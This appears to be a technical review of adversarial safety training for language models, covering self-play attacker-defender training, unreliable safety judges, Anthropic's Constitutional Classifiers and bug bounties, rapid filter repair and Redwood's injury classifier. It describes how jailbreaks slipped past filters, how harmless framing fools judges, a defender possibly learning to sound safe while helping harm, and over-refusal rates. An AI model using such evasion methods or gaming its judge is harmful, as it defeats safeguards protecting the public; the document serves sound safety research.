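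In the proof, the defender receives a reward of −1 for an unsafe answer and zero or more for a safe one. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender answers some prompt unsafely. The defender would always receive −1 against an attacker that sent only this prompt. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's average reward must be −1. But the defender could earn at least zero by refusing every prompt, so it would gain by changing its strategy, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

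The most important assumption is that training reaches an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't guarantee this. They point out that nearly all of the defender's replies were harmless by the end of training, but those were replies to its own attacker. At the equilibrium in the theorem, the defender would answer every prompt safely. The trained 14-billion-parameter model still gave harmful answers to 37.2% of disguised requests, so it had not reached that equilibrium.

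The proof also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt. But in training, the attacker rewrites requests it is given and earns less reward if it changes their intent. It also shares its parameters with the defender, although the theorem lets each player choose its strategy freely. In a sample from one Llama model, the attacker refused to write 25% of its attacks, which the researchers attribute to Llama's existing tendency to refuse.

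The proof also requires that a refusal never earn less than zero and that a harmful answer always earn less than zero. With the formula for $G$, both conditions hold only if $r_{\text{harm}}$ is larger than $r_{\text{ref}}$. If the two are equal, a harmful answer to a request that the judge labels harmless scores zero, which would count as safe under the theorem. "Safe" here also means only that the judge labels the answer safe.

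The extra rewards for format and intent mean that one player's gain no longer equals the other's loss. Liu and colleagues therefore treat these rewards as approximate limits on the strategies each player may use. But one of these limits bars the defender from refusing harmless requests, which rules out the always-refusing defender used in the proof. The proof then requires a different fallback, such as a defender that refuses only harmful requests and answers all others safely.

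Finally, the proof assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt, while chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose the equilibrium value of the game is zero, and the defender answers some prompt harmfully 10% of the time and earns 0.5 the rest of the time. It averages 0.35 on that prompt, which is more than the equilibrium value, so the attacker has no reason to send it, and the defender can still have harmful answers to it at equilibrium.

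*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces the earlier guarantee, which holds only on average, with a stricter one. It uses a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives its best possible response to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. If every prompt has some safe reply that earns at least zero, this defender never gives an unsafe one, because the safe reply would earn more. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the defender already responds optimally to every prompt, which is most of what a builder wants to achieve. Training can directly improve the defender only on prompts it receives, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models.

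### The 2026 successors

MAGIC uses separate models to attack and defend. Wen and colleagues argue that these opposite goals would pull a shared set of parameters in conflicting directions. They first train the attacker on examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request, since a model with ordinary safety training often refuses to write attacks. They then train the two models in turn, freezing one while the other learns.

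Several of the same researchers extended the method in *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, November 2026). *DACE* rewards the attacker for variety and trains the defender on old attacks as well as new ones. They report results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Disguised harmful requests that worked | Strongest automated single-turn attack | Multi-turn attack | Disguised harmless requests answered |
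|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 75.0% | 94.9% | 99.2% |
| Self-RedTeam | 44.2% | 66.9% | 89.9% | 98.0% |
| MAGIC | 19.8% | 54.7% | 85.4% | 96.8% |
| DACE | 6.8% | 42.8% | 79.1% | 99.4% |

Each method improved on the one before, but the first column may overstate the gains from MAGIC and DACE, because both were trained with rewards from Qwen3Guard, the judge that also scored that column. The gains are much smaller on the automated single-turn attacks, which GPT-4o judged. The multi-turn attack gets ten strategies for each harmful goal and succeeds if any one of them works, which partly explains the high figures. None of the three methods trained the defender on attacks spread over several turns.

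### Attackers that repeat one kind of attack

The questions about invisibility showed this problem in 2022 with a target that never changed. To test whether a changing target helps, Liu and colleagues trained another attacker against a fixed defender. GPT-4o then sorted about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 general tactics. The most common tactic accounted for 86.3% of attacks against the fixed defender, compared with 29.8% in self-play.

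The researchers summarized the spread using entropy. If a share $p_i$ of attacks uses tactic $i$, the effective number of tactics is

$$2^H, \quad \text{where } H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The number is 4 when an attacker uses four tactics equally often and close to 1 when it heavily favors one. It was 4.6 for the attacker trained through self-play and 1.9 for the one trained against a fixed opponent. A changing target kept the attacks more varied, as it did for the human breakers in the 20-round study.

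Yu and colleagues tested MAGIC's attacker on four models it had never trained against. Its average success rate was 33.5% before training, rose to 43.9% after 150 steps of reinforcement learning, and fell to 14.3% after 300 steps, when it did worse than the untrained attacker on all four models. A defender that keeps training against an attacker that has weakened like this gets little useful practice.

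DACE addresses this with a grid of 12 types of harm and 10 styles of attack, which makes 120 cells. The program keeps an archive of successful attacks and measures the entropy $H$ of their distribution over the cells. A new attack $x$ earns a bonus for making that distribution more even:

$$R_{\text{div}}(x) = \max\left(0, \; \frac{H(\text{archive with } x) - H(\text{archive})}{\text{largest increase any single attack could give}}\right)$$

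An attack in the emptiest cell earns the full bonus of about 1, no matter how large the archive grows. Without the division, the bonus would shrink toward zero as attacks accumulated. Failed attacks earn half the bonus. DACE's attacker kept improving, and after 300 steps it succeeded 67.7% of the time against the same four models.

In the last 15 steps of training, attacks by DACE's attacker covered 88% of the grid, compared with 46% for MAGIC's. DACE's attacker used most of those cells rarely, so its attacks were hardly more evenly spread than MAGIC's. The reported entropies correspond to about 32 equally used cells for DACE and 29 for MAGIC. DACE's attacker also labels each of its own attacks with a cell, so it could in principle earn the bonus by mislabeling them. Yu and colleagues audited this risk.

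### Players that go in circles

Even in very simple games, two players that keep adapting to each other may never settle down. Suppose the attacker chooses a number $x$, the defender chooses $y$, and the defender's reward is $xy$. The only equilibrium is at zero for both. If each repeatedly takes a small step of size $\eta$ in the direction that improves its own result, the updates are

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t$$

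It follows that $x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$. The players circle the equilibrium and move further from it with every step, even though each is improving against its current opponent.

In safety training, a defender could similarly learn to stop a second kind of attack, forget how to stop the first, and have to relearn that when the attacker returns to the first kind. A common remedy is to replay old attacks. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), a single model plays both attacker and defender. It stores cases where either role did badly and revisits them, favoring those with low rewards and those it has seldom revisited.

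For each stored attack, DACE counts how often it has worked ($s$) and failed ($f$), and estimates its chance of working as $(1 + s)/(2 + s + f)$. A new attack that has worked once starts at 2/3. DACE multiplies both counts by 0.9 every round, so old results gradually matter less as the defender changes. It then picks attacks for practice partly at random, so that those with uncertain estimates are also tried again.

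Yu and colleagues measure forgetting by taking attacks that worked at step $t_0$ and calculating how much their success rate has changed by a later step $t$:

$$F(t_0, t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{ASR}_t(x) - \text{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\right]$$

where $\text{ASR}_t(x)$ is how often attack $x$ works at step $t$. This can miss the very cycles that matter. Imagine an attack that works 80% of the time at step 100, 5% at step 200 and 70% at step 300. Between steps 100 and 300, $F$ is −10 percentage points, which suggests improvement, although the defender has lost most of what it had learned by step 200.

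Their other test is more convincing. They saved attackers and defenders from different rounds and played every attacker against every defender. Later defenders consistently did better against each attacker, and no attacker from an earlier round succeeded more than 1.88% of the time. This training run therefore showed no sign of the models cycling through the same strategies. The test covers only attackers from the same run, so it gives little evidence about whether defenders forget how to resist other kinds of attack.

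### Defenders that refuse too much

A defender can avoid most harmful answers by refusing almost everything. Liu and colleagues compared their method with latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well while an attacker disturbs its internal activations. Latent adversarial training made harmful answers rare in the Llama model, but it also reduced the share of harmless requests the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%.

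Including harmless requests in the game reduces this problem but doesn't always solve it. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning and the chat data from their method, the Llama model answered 52.8% of disguised harmless requests, compared with 98.4% before training. With the full method, it answered 93.6%. Qwen models did much better than Llama without private reasoning, so a method that avoids excessive refusals in one family of models can fail in another.

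Refusals also increased when the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with MAGIC. The model answered 88.8% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, down from 93.6%, and its chat score fell from 38.1% to 31.0%. With DACE, scores fell less on both measures of refusing harmless requests, and the chat score rose to 41.5%.

### Rewards for fooling the judge

Automated judges make many mistakes. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) used a group of judges that labeled 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and 37.9% of safe responses as hazardous. Its developers had tuned the group to miss few hazardous responses, and these error rates were the best balance among the combinations they tested.

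If a share $p$ of a chatbot's responses is really unsafe, a judge with these error rates would report

$$0.836\,p + 0.379\,(1 - p)$$

A chatbot that is unsafe 5% of the time would score 40.2%, and one that is unsafe 10% of the time would score 42.5%. The benchmark's developers warn against treating the absolute rates as precise. They compare each system with a fixed reference to cancel some of the error, but note that error rates may differ between systems.

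Different judges can also give very different results for the same replies. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested a dedicated safety classifier and three general chat models as judges. The classifier caught 97% of harmful replies, while the chat models caught between 6% and 65%. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two newer judges produced attack success rates that differed by about 30% for two of the models tested.

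Errors that the defender can exploit are the greater danger for training. In the same audit of judges, wrapping an unchanged harmful reply in harmless framing reversed the chat models' verdicts 57% to 100% of the time. Such framing reversed at most 6.7% of the dedicated classifier's verdicts, but an attack that used the classifier's internal parameters reversed 21 out of 30. A defender rewarded by a weak judge could learn to sound safe while still giving harmful help.

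Liu and colleagues checked whether Self-RedTeam's gains came from exploiting the judge's mistakes. They trained one model with WildGuard as the judge and another with Qwen3Guard, then scored both with WildGuard. The model trained with Qwen3Guard did better on 8 of 11 measures. If the gains had come from exploiting mistakes particular to WildGuard, the model trained with WildGuard should have done better. Attacks also succeeded less often after training when other judges scored them. These results are good evidence against a loophole specific to WildGuard, but they would not reveal mistakes that all the judges share.

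*TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge alongside the attacker and defender, on the grounds that a fixed judge can't stay reliable as the other two change. This could close loopholes as they appear, but the judge still needs a reliable source of correct verdicts to learn from. If those verdicts come from the other two models, all three could learn the same mistake.

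## Safety classifiers on current language models

Companies train their chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but some prompts, known as jailbreaks, get around that training. Developers therefore also put filters outside the chatbot, as Xu and colleagues did with BlenderBot. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the filters Anthropic built for its chatbot Claude. For the fix step, the researchers first trained the language model itself on attacks that had worked. The repairs didn't reliably carry over from one setting to another, such as from ordinary text to computer code, so the researchers turned to separate classifiers.

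The 2019 classifier screened for any offensive message, while Anthropic's classifiers screen only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the questions in such a field. They reason that a non-expert would need correct help with many separate steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so an attack that works only occasionally would be of little use.

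### From written rules to a filter

1. **Write the rules.** A "constitution" lists harmful and harmless kinds of content in plain language. Explaining high-school chemistry is on the harmless list, and purifying restricted chemicals is on the harmful one.
2. **Generate examples.** A language model without safety training writes prompts and replies for every category.
3. **Vary them.** Other programs translate and paraphrase the examples or rewrite them in the style of known attacks. A language model also invents new attacks.
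4. **Train two classifiers.** One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads Claude's reply.
5. **Attack.** Paid breakers try to get past both.
6. **Repair.** The builder changes the rules, the generated data or the thresholds, and retrains.

The half of the constitution that describes harmless content produces safe examples close to the forbidden subject, unlike the small talk used in 2019. Sharma and colleagues found this half essential for limiting needless refusals.

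Users see Claude's reply as it appears, so the second classifier can't wait for the end. After each token $t$, it produces a score $s_t$ between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system cuts the reply off. For a reply of $T$ tokens with label $y$ (1 if harmful, 0 if not), training minimizes

$$\lambda L_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_{\text{BCE}}(y, p_t), \qquad p_t = (1-\omega)\, s_t + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} s_\tau$$

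$L_{\text{BCE}}$ is a penalty that grows as the prediction $p_t$ moves away from the label. $L_{\text{NTP}}$ is the usual next-token prediction loss, included with weight $\lambda$ to keep the model from fitting the labels too closely. The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

The maximum matches how the system works in use, where one high score is enough to stop a reply. Suppose a harmless reply has token scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. The user loses the reply at the second token, even though the last score is low. With $\omega = 1$, the prediction stays at 0.9 from the second token on, so the training loss penalizes the false positive. Training on the maximum from the start can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would affect the parameters.

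### The first paid breakers

Anthropic ran the first large test as a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for the faults they find. It invited 405 of about 800 applicants, and 183 of them were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it over two months (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417 hours). The estimate may be too high because it relies partly on participants' own reports of their time.

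Each breaker tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report. The researchers had an unguarded model answer the same questions and turned its answers into a checklist of key information for each question. A language model then graded each answer a breaker obtained against the matching checklist. An answer counted as a break if it scored at least half the average of the unguarded answers. For most of the program, breakers could revise a report once after learning which of their answers had passed.

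None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions by this standard, although nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, and no breaker's combined reports answered more than six. The stricter figures may make the system look more robust than it was, because breakers were paid in full for half that detail and had little reason to look for more.

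One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. They didn't count it as a classifier failure, but an attacker would still have obtained the information.

Sharma and colleagues also found that the most successful reports mainly exploited the judge's scoring, and they thought many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores implied. They acknowledged that the checklists did not reliably separate harmless background knowledge from practical help, which could cause errors in either direction.

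Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, since an attack that works on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. By that standard, the breakers found several gaps. Sharma and colleagues answer this kind of objection with a simple model of a process with many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, as the best breaker did, the chance of succeeding at every step of a ten-step process is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. But the steps are unlikely to be independent or equally hard, and an attacker may find a missing answer elsewhere. The researchers offer the model only as an illustration.

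To see what each part of the defense contributed, the researchers replayed a tenth of the breakers' prompts, chosen at random, against different systems.

| System | Prompts that worked |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Claude with its usual safety training | about 14% |
| The same, with the input classifier | 2% |
| The same, with both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to only about one prompt in six. The researchers think this is because breakers changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the filter. Claude's own training did little to reduce harmful answers to these prompts, and nearly all of the protection came from the classifiers.

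The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, far too much for everyday use. Blocking that much also makes a filter hard to bypass.

### A version people could use

The researchers then expanded the list of harmless content, reset the thresholds, generated more varied examples and switched to a smaller, cheaper language model for the classifiers. When it covered the same subject matter as the prototype, the new version refused about 1.74% of traffic, and fewer of the old attacks worked.

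The better-known figures come from a version that covers only chemical weapons. On a large set of machine-generated attacks, the classifiers reduced the success rate against Claude from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. Running the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%.

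Most of the fall from 44% to 0.38% therefore came from better classifiers, but some came from guarding a narrower subject. The evidence of robustness is also weaker for the later version, because the study tested it only with automated attacks and older prompts. The researchers had chosen its thresholds to catch as many of their generated attacks as possible within set limits on false alarms, which may also have improved the result.

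### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude online for a week and invited anyone to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part, nearly twice as many as were active in the bounty program. They spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. All 339 passed the first question, so the count apparently leaves out people who didn't pass it.

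For the first five days, nobody got answers to all eight questions. Four participants (one a team of two) did so in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and that another had a borderline one, because it involved supplying part of an answer and adapting the attack to several questions. The other two got all the answers with methods that didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 during the week, and it paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

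The filter failed either once or four times, depending on how a break is defined, but in all four cases someone who wanted the eight answers would have had them.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in at least one respect, because breakers learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. The grader mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question, but Anthropic found that a corrected grader would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of all submissions.

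Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants could keep working on the same target. In normal use, Anthropic could have watched for people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and repaired them once somebody got through. The challenge therefore had one attack phase and no fix step, though Anthropic said it would use the results to improve later versions.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

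*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026), the next published version, began by retesting the earlier design, and this time breakers found universal jailbreaks. One weakness was that the output classifier read Claude's reply without the user's prompt, and some harmful replies looked harmless alone, much like the cruel answers that fooled single-turn classifiers in 2019.

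Getting past the filters often made Claude's answers worse. On a test of graduate-level science questions, one Claude model scored 74.2% normally, but 49% and 32.3% under two of the attacks. The size of that range worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that someone could find an attack that does less damage to the answers.

#### Reading both sides

The researchers fixed the problem with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then checks the reply in the context of that prompt as the model generates it. They didn't need new training examples because their existing input classifier already worked well on whole exchanges. But it was a larger model than the old output classifier, and the system cost about 50% more to run.

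They reduced the compute needed by checking in two stages. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which makes the decision. The small classifier can raise many false alarms, because each one only leads to a second check. It uses about a third as much compute as the large one and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the two stages together use about $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ times the compute of checking everything with the large classifier. The rest of the savings came from newer models and more efficient software.

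Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses two stages. OpenAI's first stage looks for a sensitive topic such as biology, while theirs looks for signs of an attack.

#### Reading the model's own activations

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. While Claude writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them at each token to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. Because Claude computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, the researchers calculated that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

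Training the probe raises a problem that the 2025 classifier also faced. Two exchanges may have the same innocent opening, while only one goes on to become harmful. If training pushes every token's score toward the label of the whole exchange, the probe learns to give the opening a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at token $t$ by

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

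where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's raw score averaged over the last 16 tokens, with higher values meaning more harmful, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the weights differ. With $\tau = 1$ and scores of −4, −4 and 3, the third token has 99.8% of the weight. The probe can therefore rate an innocent opening as harmless without much penalty, but it pays heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange. The averaging keeps a single odd token from stopping a reply.

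When the probe's score is high enough, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The pair did better than either alone on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, probably because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers.

#### What the breakers found

Breakers attacked all four designs, again trying to get answers to eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk break if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

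| System | High-risk breaks | Attempts | Breaks per million attempts | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 attacks on the earlier design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. One attack on the exchange classifier did so, after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty program got all eight answers from the last two systems. An estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version produced one high-risk break, which took 30 hours to find. Experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

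The evidence for lower cost is stronger than the evidence for greater robustness. The final version had one high-risk break in 198,000 attempts. At the earlier design's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The final version may well be harder to break, but this result can't establish it. The tests also differed in other ways, including the Claude model behind the filter and, for some systems, the questions and payments.

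The headline comparisons also depend on the baseline. The fortyfold reduction in computation is relative to the compute-heavy exchange classifier, and the reduction relative to the earlier design is about 29-fold. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final version's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of the 2025 study. But their rebuilt copy of the earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of that improvement doesn't come from the new architecture.

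The final version's refusal rate of 0.05%, or one exchange in 2,000, comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the classifiers scored real traffic without affecting users. The rate counts everything the system would have refused, including real attempts to get dangerous information, so the false alarm rate must be somewhat lower.

### Repairing a filter from one example

A year or more passed between these published versions, but a new jailbreak can spread much faster. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how quickly a builder could repair a filter after first seeing a new attack. They assumed that the builder could recognize a successful attack afterward, for example by reviewing stored conversations.

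A few examples of an attack are normally too few to train a classifier on. Peng and colleagues therefore had a language model summarize how an observed attack worked and write similar attacks for other harmful requests. They generated 1,000 attacks of each of six kinds, added harmless queries, and retrained a classifier that reads the user's prompt. Then they adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same.

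After the classifier was retrained on one example of each kind of attack, new attacks of the same kinds succeeded 99.6% less often, averaged over three chatbots. Altered versions that the classifier hadn't seen succeeded 93.6% less often. The researchers also tried four methods that required fewer resources. One of these, automatically written text-matching rules, worked well on attacks of the same kind but much less well on the altered versions. All five methods increased refusals of harmless queries, and retraining increased them least. That comparison may favor retraining, because the harmless training queries came from the same collection as the test queries.

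The 2019 fix step needed 1,000 successful attacks from crowdworkers in each round. Rapid response trains on a similar number for each kind of attack, but a person has to find only the first. It also tracks the refusal rate during the repair, whereas the 2019 repairs increased false alarms.

The 2019 test was more demanding because people looked for new ways to beat each repaired classifier. Peng and colleagues chose their altered attacks in advance, so nobody adapted their attacks to the repair. Their results show that a filter can learn to recognize a whole family of attacks from one example, but not how long attackers would need to find another family.

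The main differences between the two generations of classifier are these.

| | 2019 classifier | Constitutional Classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| What is guarded | Friendly chat, against any offensive message | Claude's conversations, against help with weapons of mass destruction |
| Who attacks | Crowdworkers, for points that didn't affect their pay | Selected breakers paid by results, and the public in one challenge |
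| Who judges | The worker who wrote the message | A language model with a checklist |
| What repair means | Retraining on 1,000 new attacks per round | New rules, generated examples or thresholds, or a new design |
| Which costs are measured | False alarms on test sets | Refusals in real traffic, and computing cost |

### Releases on hold in November 2026

By late 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he argues that the danger of someone using AI for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the explanation that the classifiers were "not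 yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The quoted passage doesn't specify that standard or the kinds of misuse on which the classifiers fell short.

The essay also announced a separate decision to delay training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was mainly meant to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve alignment, and that Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic had continued to release models in the preceding months, including updates to its most advanced ones.

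The pause is consistent with the January results, which concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on models available in 2025. Amodei's concerns also include cyberattacks. A more capable model can give an attacker more help each time the filter fails, so a failure rate that was acceptable for one model may be too high for its successor.

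## What surviving the attacks does and does not guarantee

Anthropic's breakers kept finding failures, but took longer to find them. Some alignment researchers have hoped that thorough attack and repair could produce a model that never fails badly. Whether a builder could ever know that it had such a model depends on what can be inferred when breakers stop finding failures.

### Christiano's proposal

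Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, set out this hope in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016). A catastrophe is an event so bad that even one is unacceptable, such as a self-driving car speeding through a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Ordinary training can't reliably prevent catastrophes, because the system may first face the situation that causes one when it is already in use. Christiano proposes repeating the loop of attack, judgment and retraining before each real task, with an adversary that invents situations for the system to act in. The system trains on each catastrophe with a reward of −1, and goes on to the real task only after the adversary has failed to cause a catastrophe a set number of times in a row.

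In an ideal version of adversarial training, the adversary searches every possible situation. Christiano points out that the corrections must eventually end if the system is a competent learner, because their number can't exceed the time it takes to learn the best catastrophe-free behavior, plus the number of real tasks. But an exhaustive search takes exponentially long, so a real adversary can try only a tiny fraction of the situations.

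The proposal also depends on the judge being able to recognize a catastrophe in any record of events, including invented ones. A powerful system might do something disastrous that looks harmless to a person, so Christiano wants the judge to be a team of people and AI that is more competent than the system being trained. There must also be some way of behaving that avoids catastrophe whatever happens. A reader of the essay commented that this is a strong assumption, since a judge that looked only at outcomes would blame the system for disasters it could not have prevented. Christiano's judge counts an episode against the system only if the system made a terrible decision and what it observed was plausible.

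The hardest condition to meet is that the adversary must be good enough that if it can't produce a catastrophe, the real world can't either. In 2018, Christiano illustrated the difficulty by supposing that the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find. A year of searching would then find 24 failures, while a million copies of the system used for a year would run into about 44.

Christiano never expected adversarial training to be enough on its own. The 2018 proposals combine it with mathematical verification and with tools for inspecting a model's internals, which could show the adversary where to look. They also narrow the goal to preventing cases where a system competently pursues the wrong aim. Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to rule out every ordinary mistake.

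### A filter for violent stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a Redwood Research project that Christiano had suggested, tested how close the method could come to eliminating one kind of failure. A language model took three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, which a classifier had to reject if it introduced an injury to any character. The researchers used a missed injury to stand in for a catastrophe because people can easily recognize injuries and missing one does no real harm.

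The researchers attacked the classifier in three ways and retrained it after each. First, hired writers composed injurious sentences that the classifier rated less than 5% likely to be injurious. GPT-3 then paraphrased those sentences, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier still missed. Finally, the writers used a tool that highlighted the words most likely to affect the classifier's score, based on the gradient. They could click on a word to see plausible replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score.

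Every version of the classifier trained on 166,210 examples, because the researchers removed one ordinary example for each adversarial one they added. They set the classifier to reject any sentence with more than about a 0.2% predicted chance of injury. This strict threshold rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but the language model could write others. People comparing filtered and unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

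| | Before the attacks | After all three kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless ordinary text rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The repairs doubled the time writers needed to find a failure. Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so the repairs seem to have left old weaknesses in place without creating many new ones.

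The training had no measurable effect on ordinary text. The classifier had already missed very few injuries, mainly because of the strict threshold, and the test was too small to detect an improvement. Even if the training had halved the expected number of misses from 2.5 to 1.25, the test would have shown two or more misses about 36% of the time. The sample of 100,033 snippets was still large for such work, since people had to label each one at least twice.

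#### The team's second thoughts

The team judged the project more harshly a few months later, in Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. They had wanted a classifier that never let an injury through, as far as they could tell, and had fallen well short. They also regretted the positive tone of their first announcement. After the paper came out, one of them spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious.

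Redwood Research traces part of the problem to its instructions, which told writers to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the sentence injurious. The writers therefore produced borderline cases, such as a hint that somebody's throat had been cut the day before, and training on such cases didn't teach the classifier to catch the worst failures. The researchers also updated the classifier only once while the writers were using the tool, and many writers found a simple trick and kept repeating it. The 20-round study had also found that attacks became less varied when its model stayed fixed.

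The team's most worrying suspicion was that the classifier had mainly learned to recognize the style of the attacks. The tool tends to produce odd word choices, and the classifier could learn to flag those without getting better at identifying injuries. Writers would then need longer to beat it, while its performance on ordinary prose stayed the same. The measurements fit this explanation, but they also fit a real improvement too small for the ordinary test to detect.

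The classifier also did not learn the attacks very well. With a threshold of 50%, it would have let through more than 99% of the tool-assisted attacks in a held-out set. Its resistance therefore came from small increases in its scores, which mattered only because the real threshold was very strict. The team thought its models were too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples.

For these reasons, the team didn't regard the project as evidence that the method can't work. They proposed more frequent updates, rewards for finding the most blatant failures, and a task in which only a capable model could fail. A weak classifier may miss an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence, whereas the catastrophes that most concern the team, such as hacking into a data center, would require skill. Those should be easier to avoid, since a system only has to refrain from causing them.

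### What a clean test shows

Suppose a later project goes better, and a test finds no failures at all. If the model fails on a share $p$ of inputs and the test draws $n$ of them independently, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still give a clean test at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

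The builder can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. This means that if the rate were higher, a test of this size would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

If a system handles 3,000 test messages without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is one in 1,000. At that rate, a service that handles a million messages a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day.

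| Messages tested, with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures allowed per million messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.001 |

The true rate may be far lower than the limit, or even zero, but the test can't show this. A similar calculation works when a test finds a few failures. The final injury classifier missed two injuries in 100,033 snippets, which gives an upper limit of about 6.3 misses in a sample of that size. On a million snippets, it might miss up to about 63.

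The limit is weaker still if the judge misses some failures. If the judge recognizes only a share $s$ of them, a clean test shows that $sp$ is below $3/n$, so the limit on the real failure rate $p$ rises to $3/(sn)$. For example, if the judge catches half of all failures, 3,000 clean results rule out only rates above one in 500.

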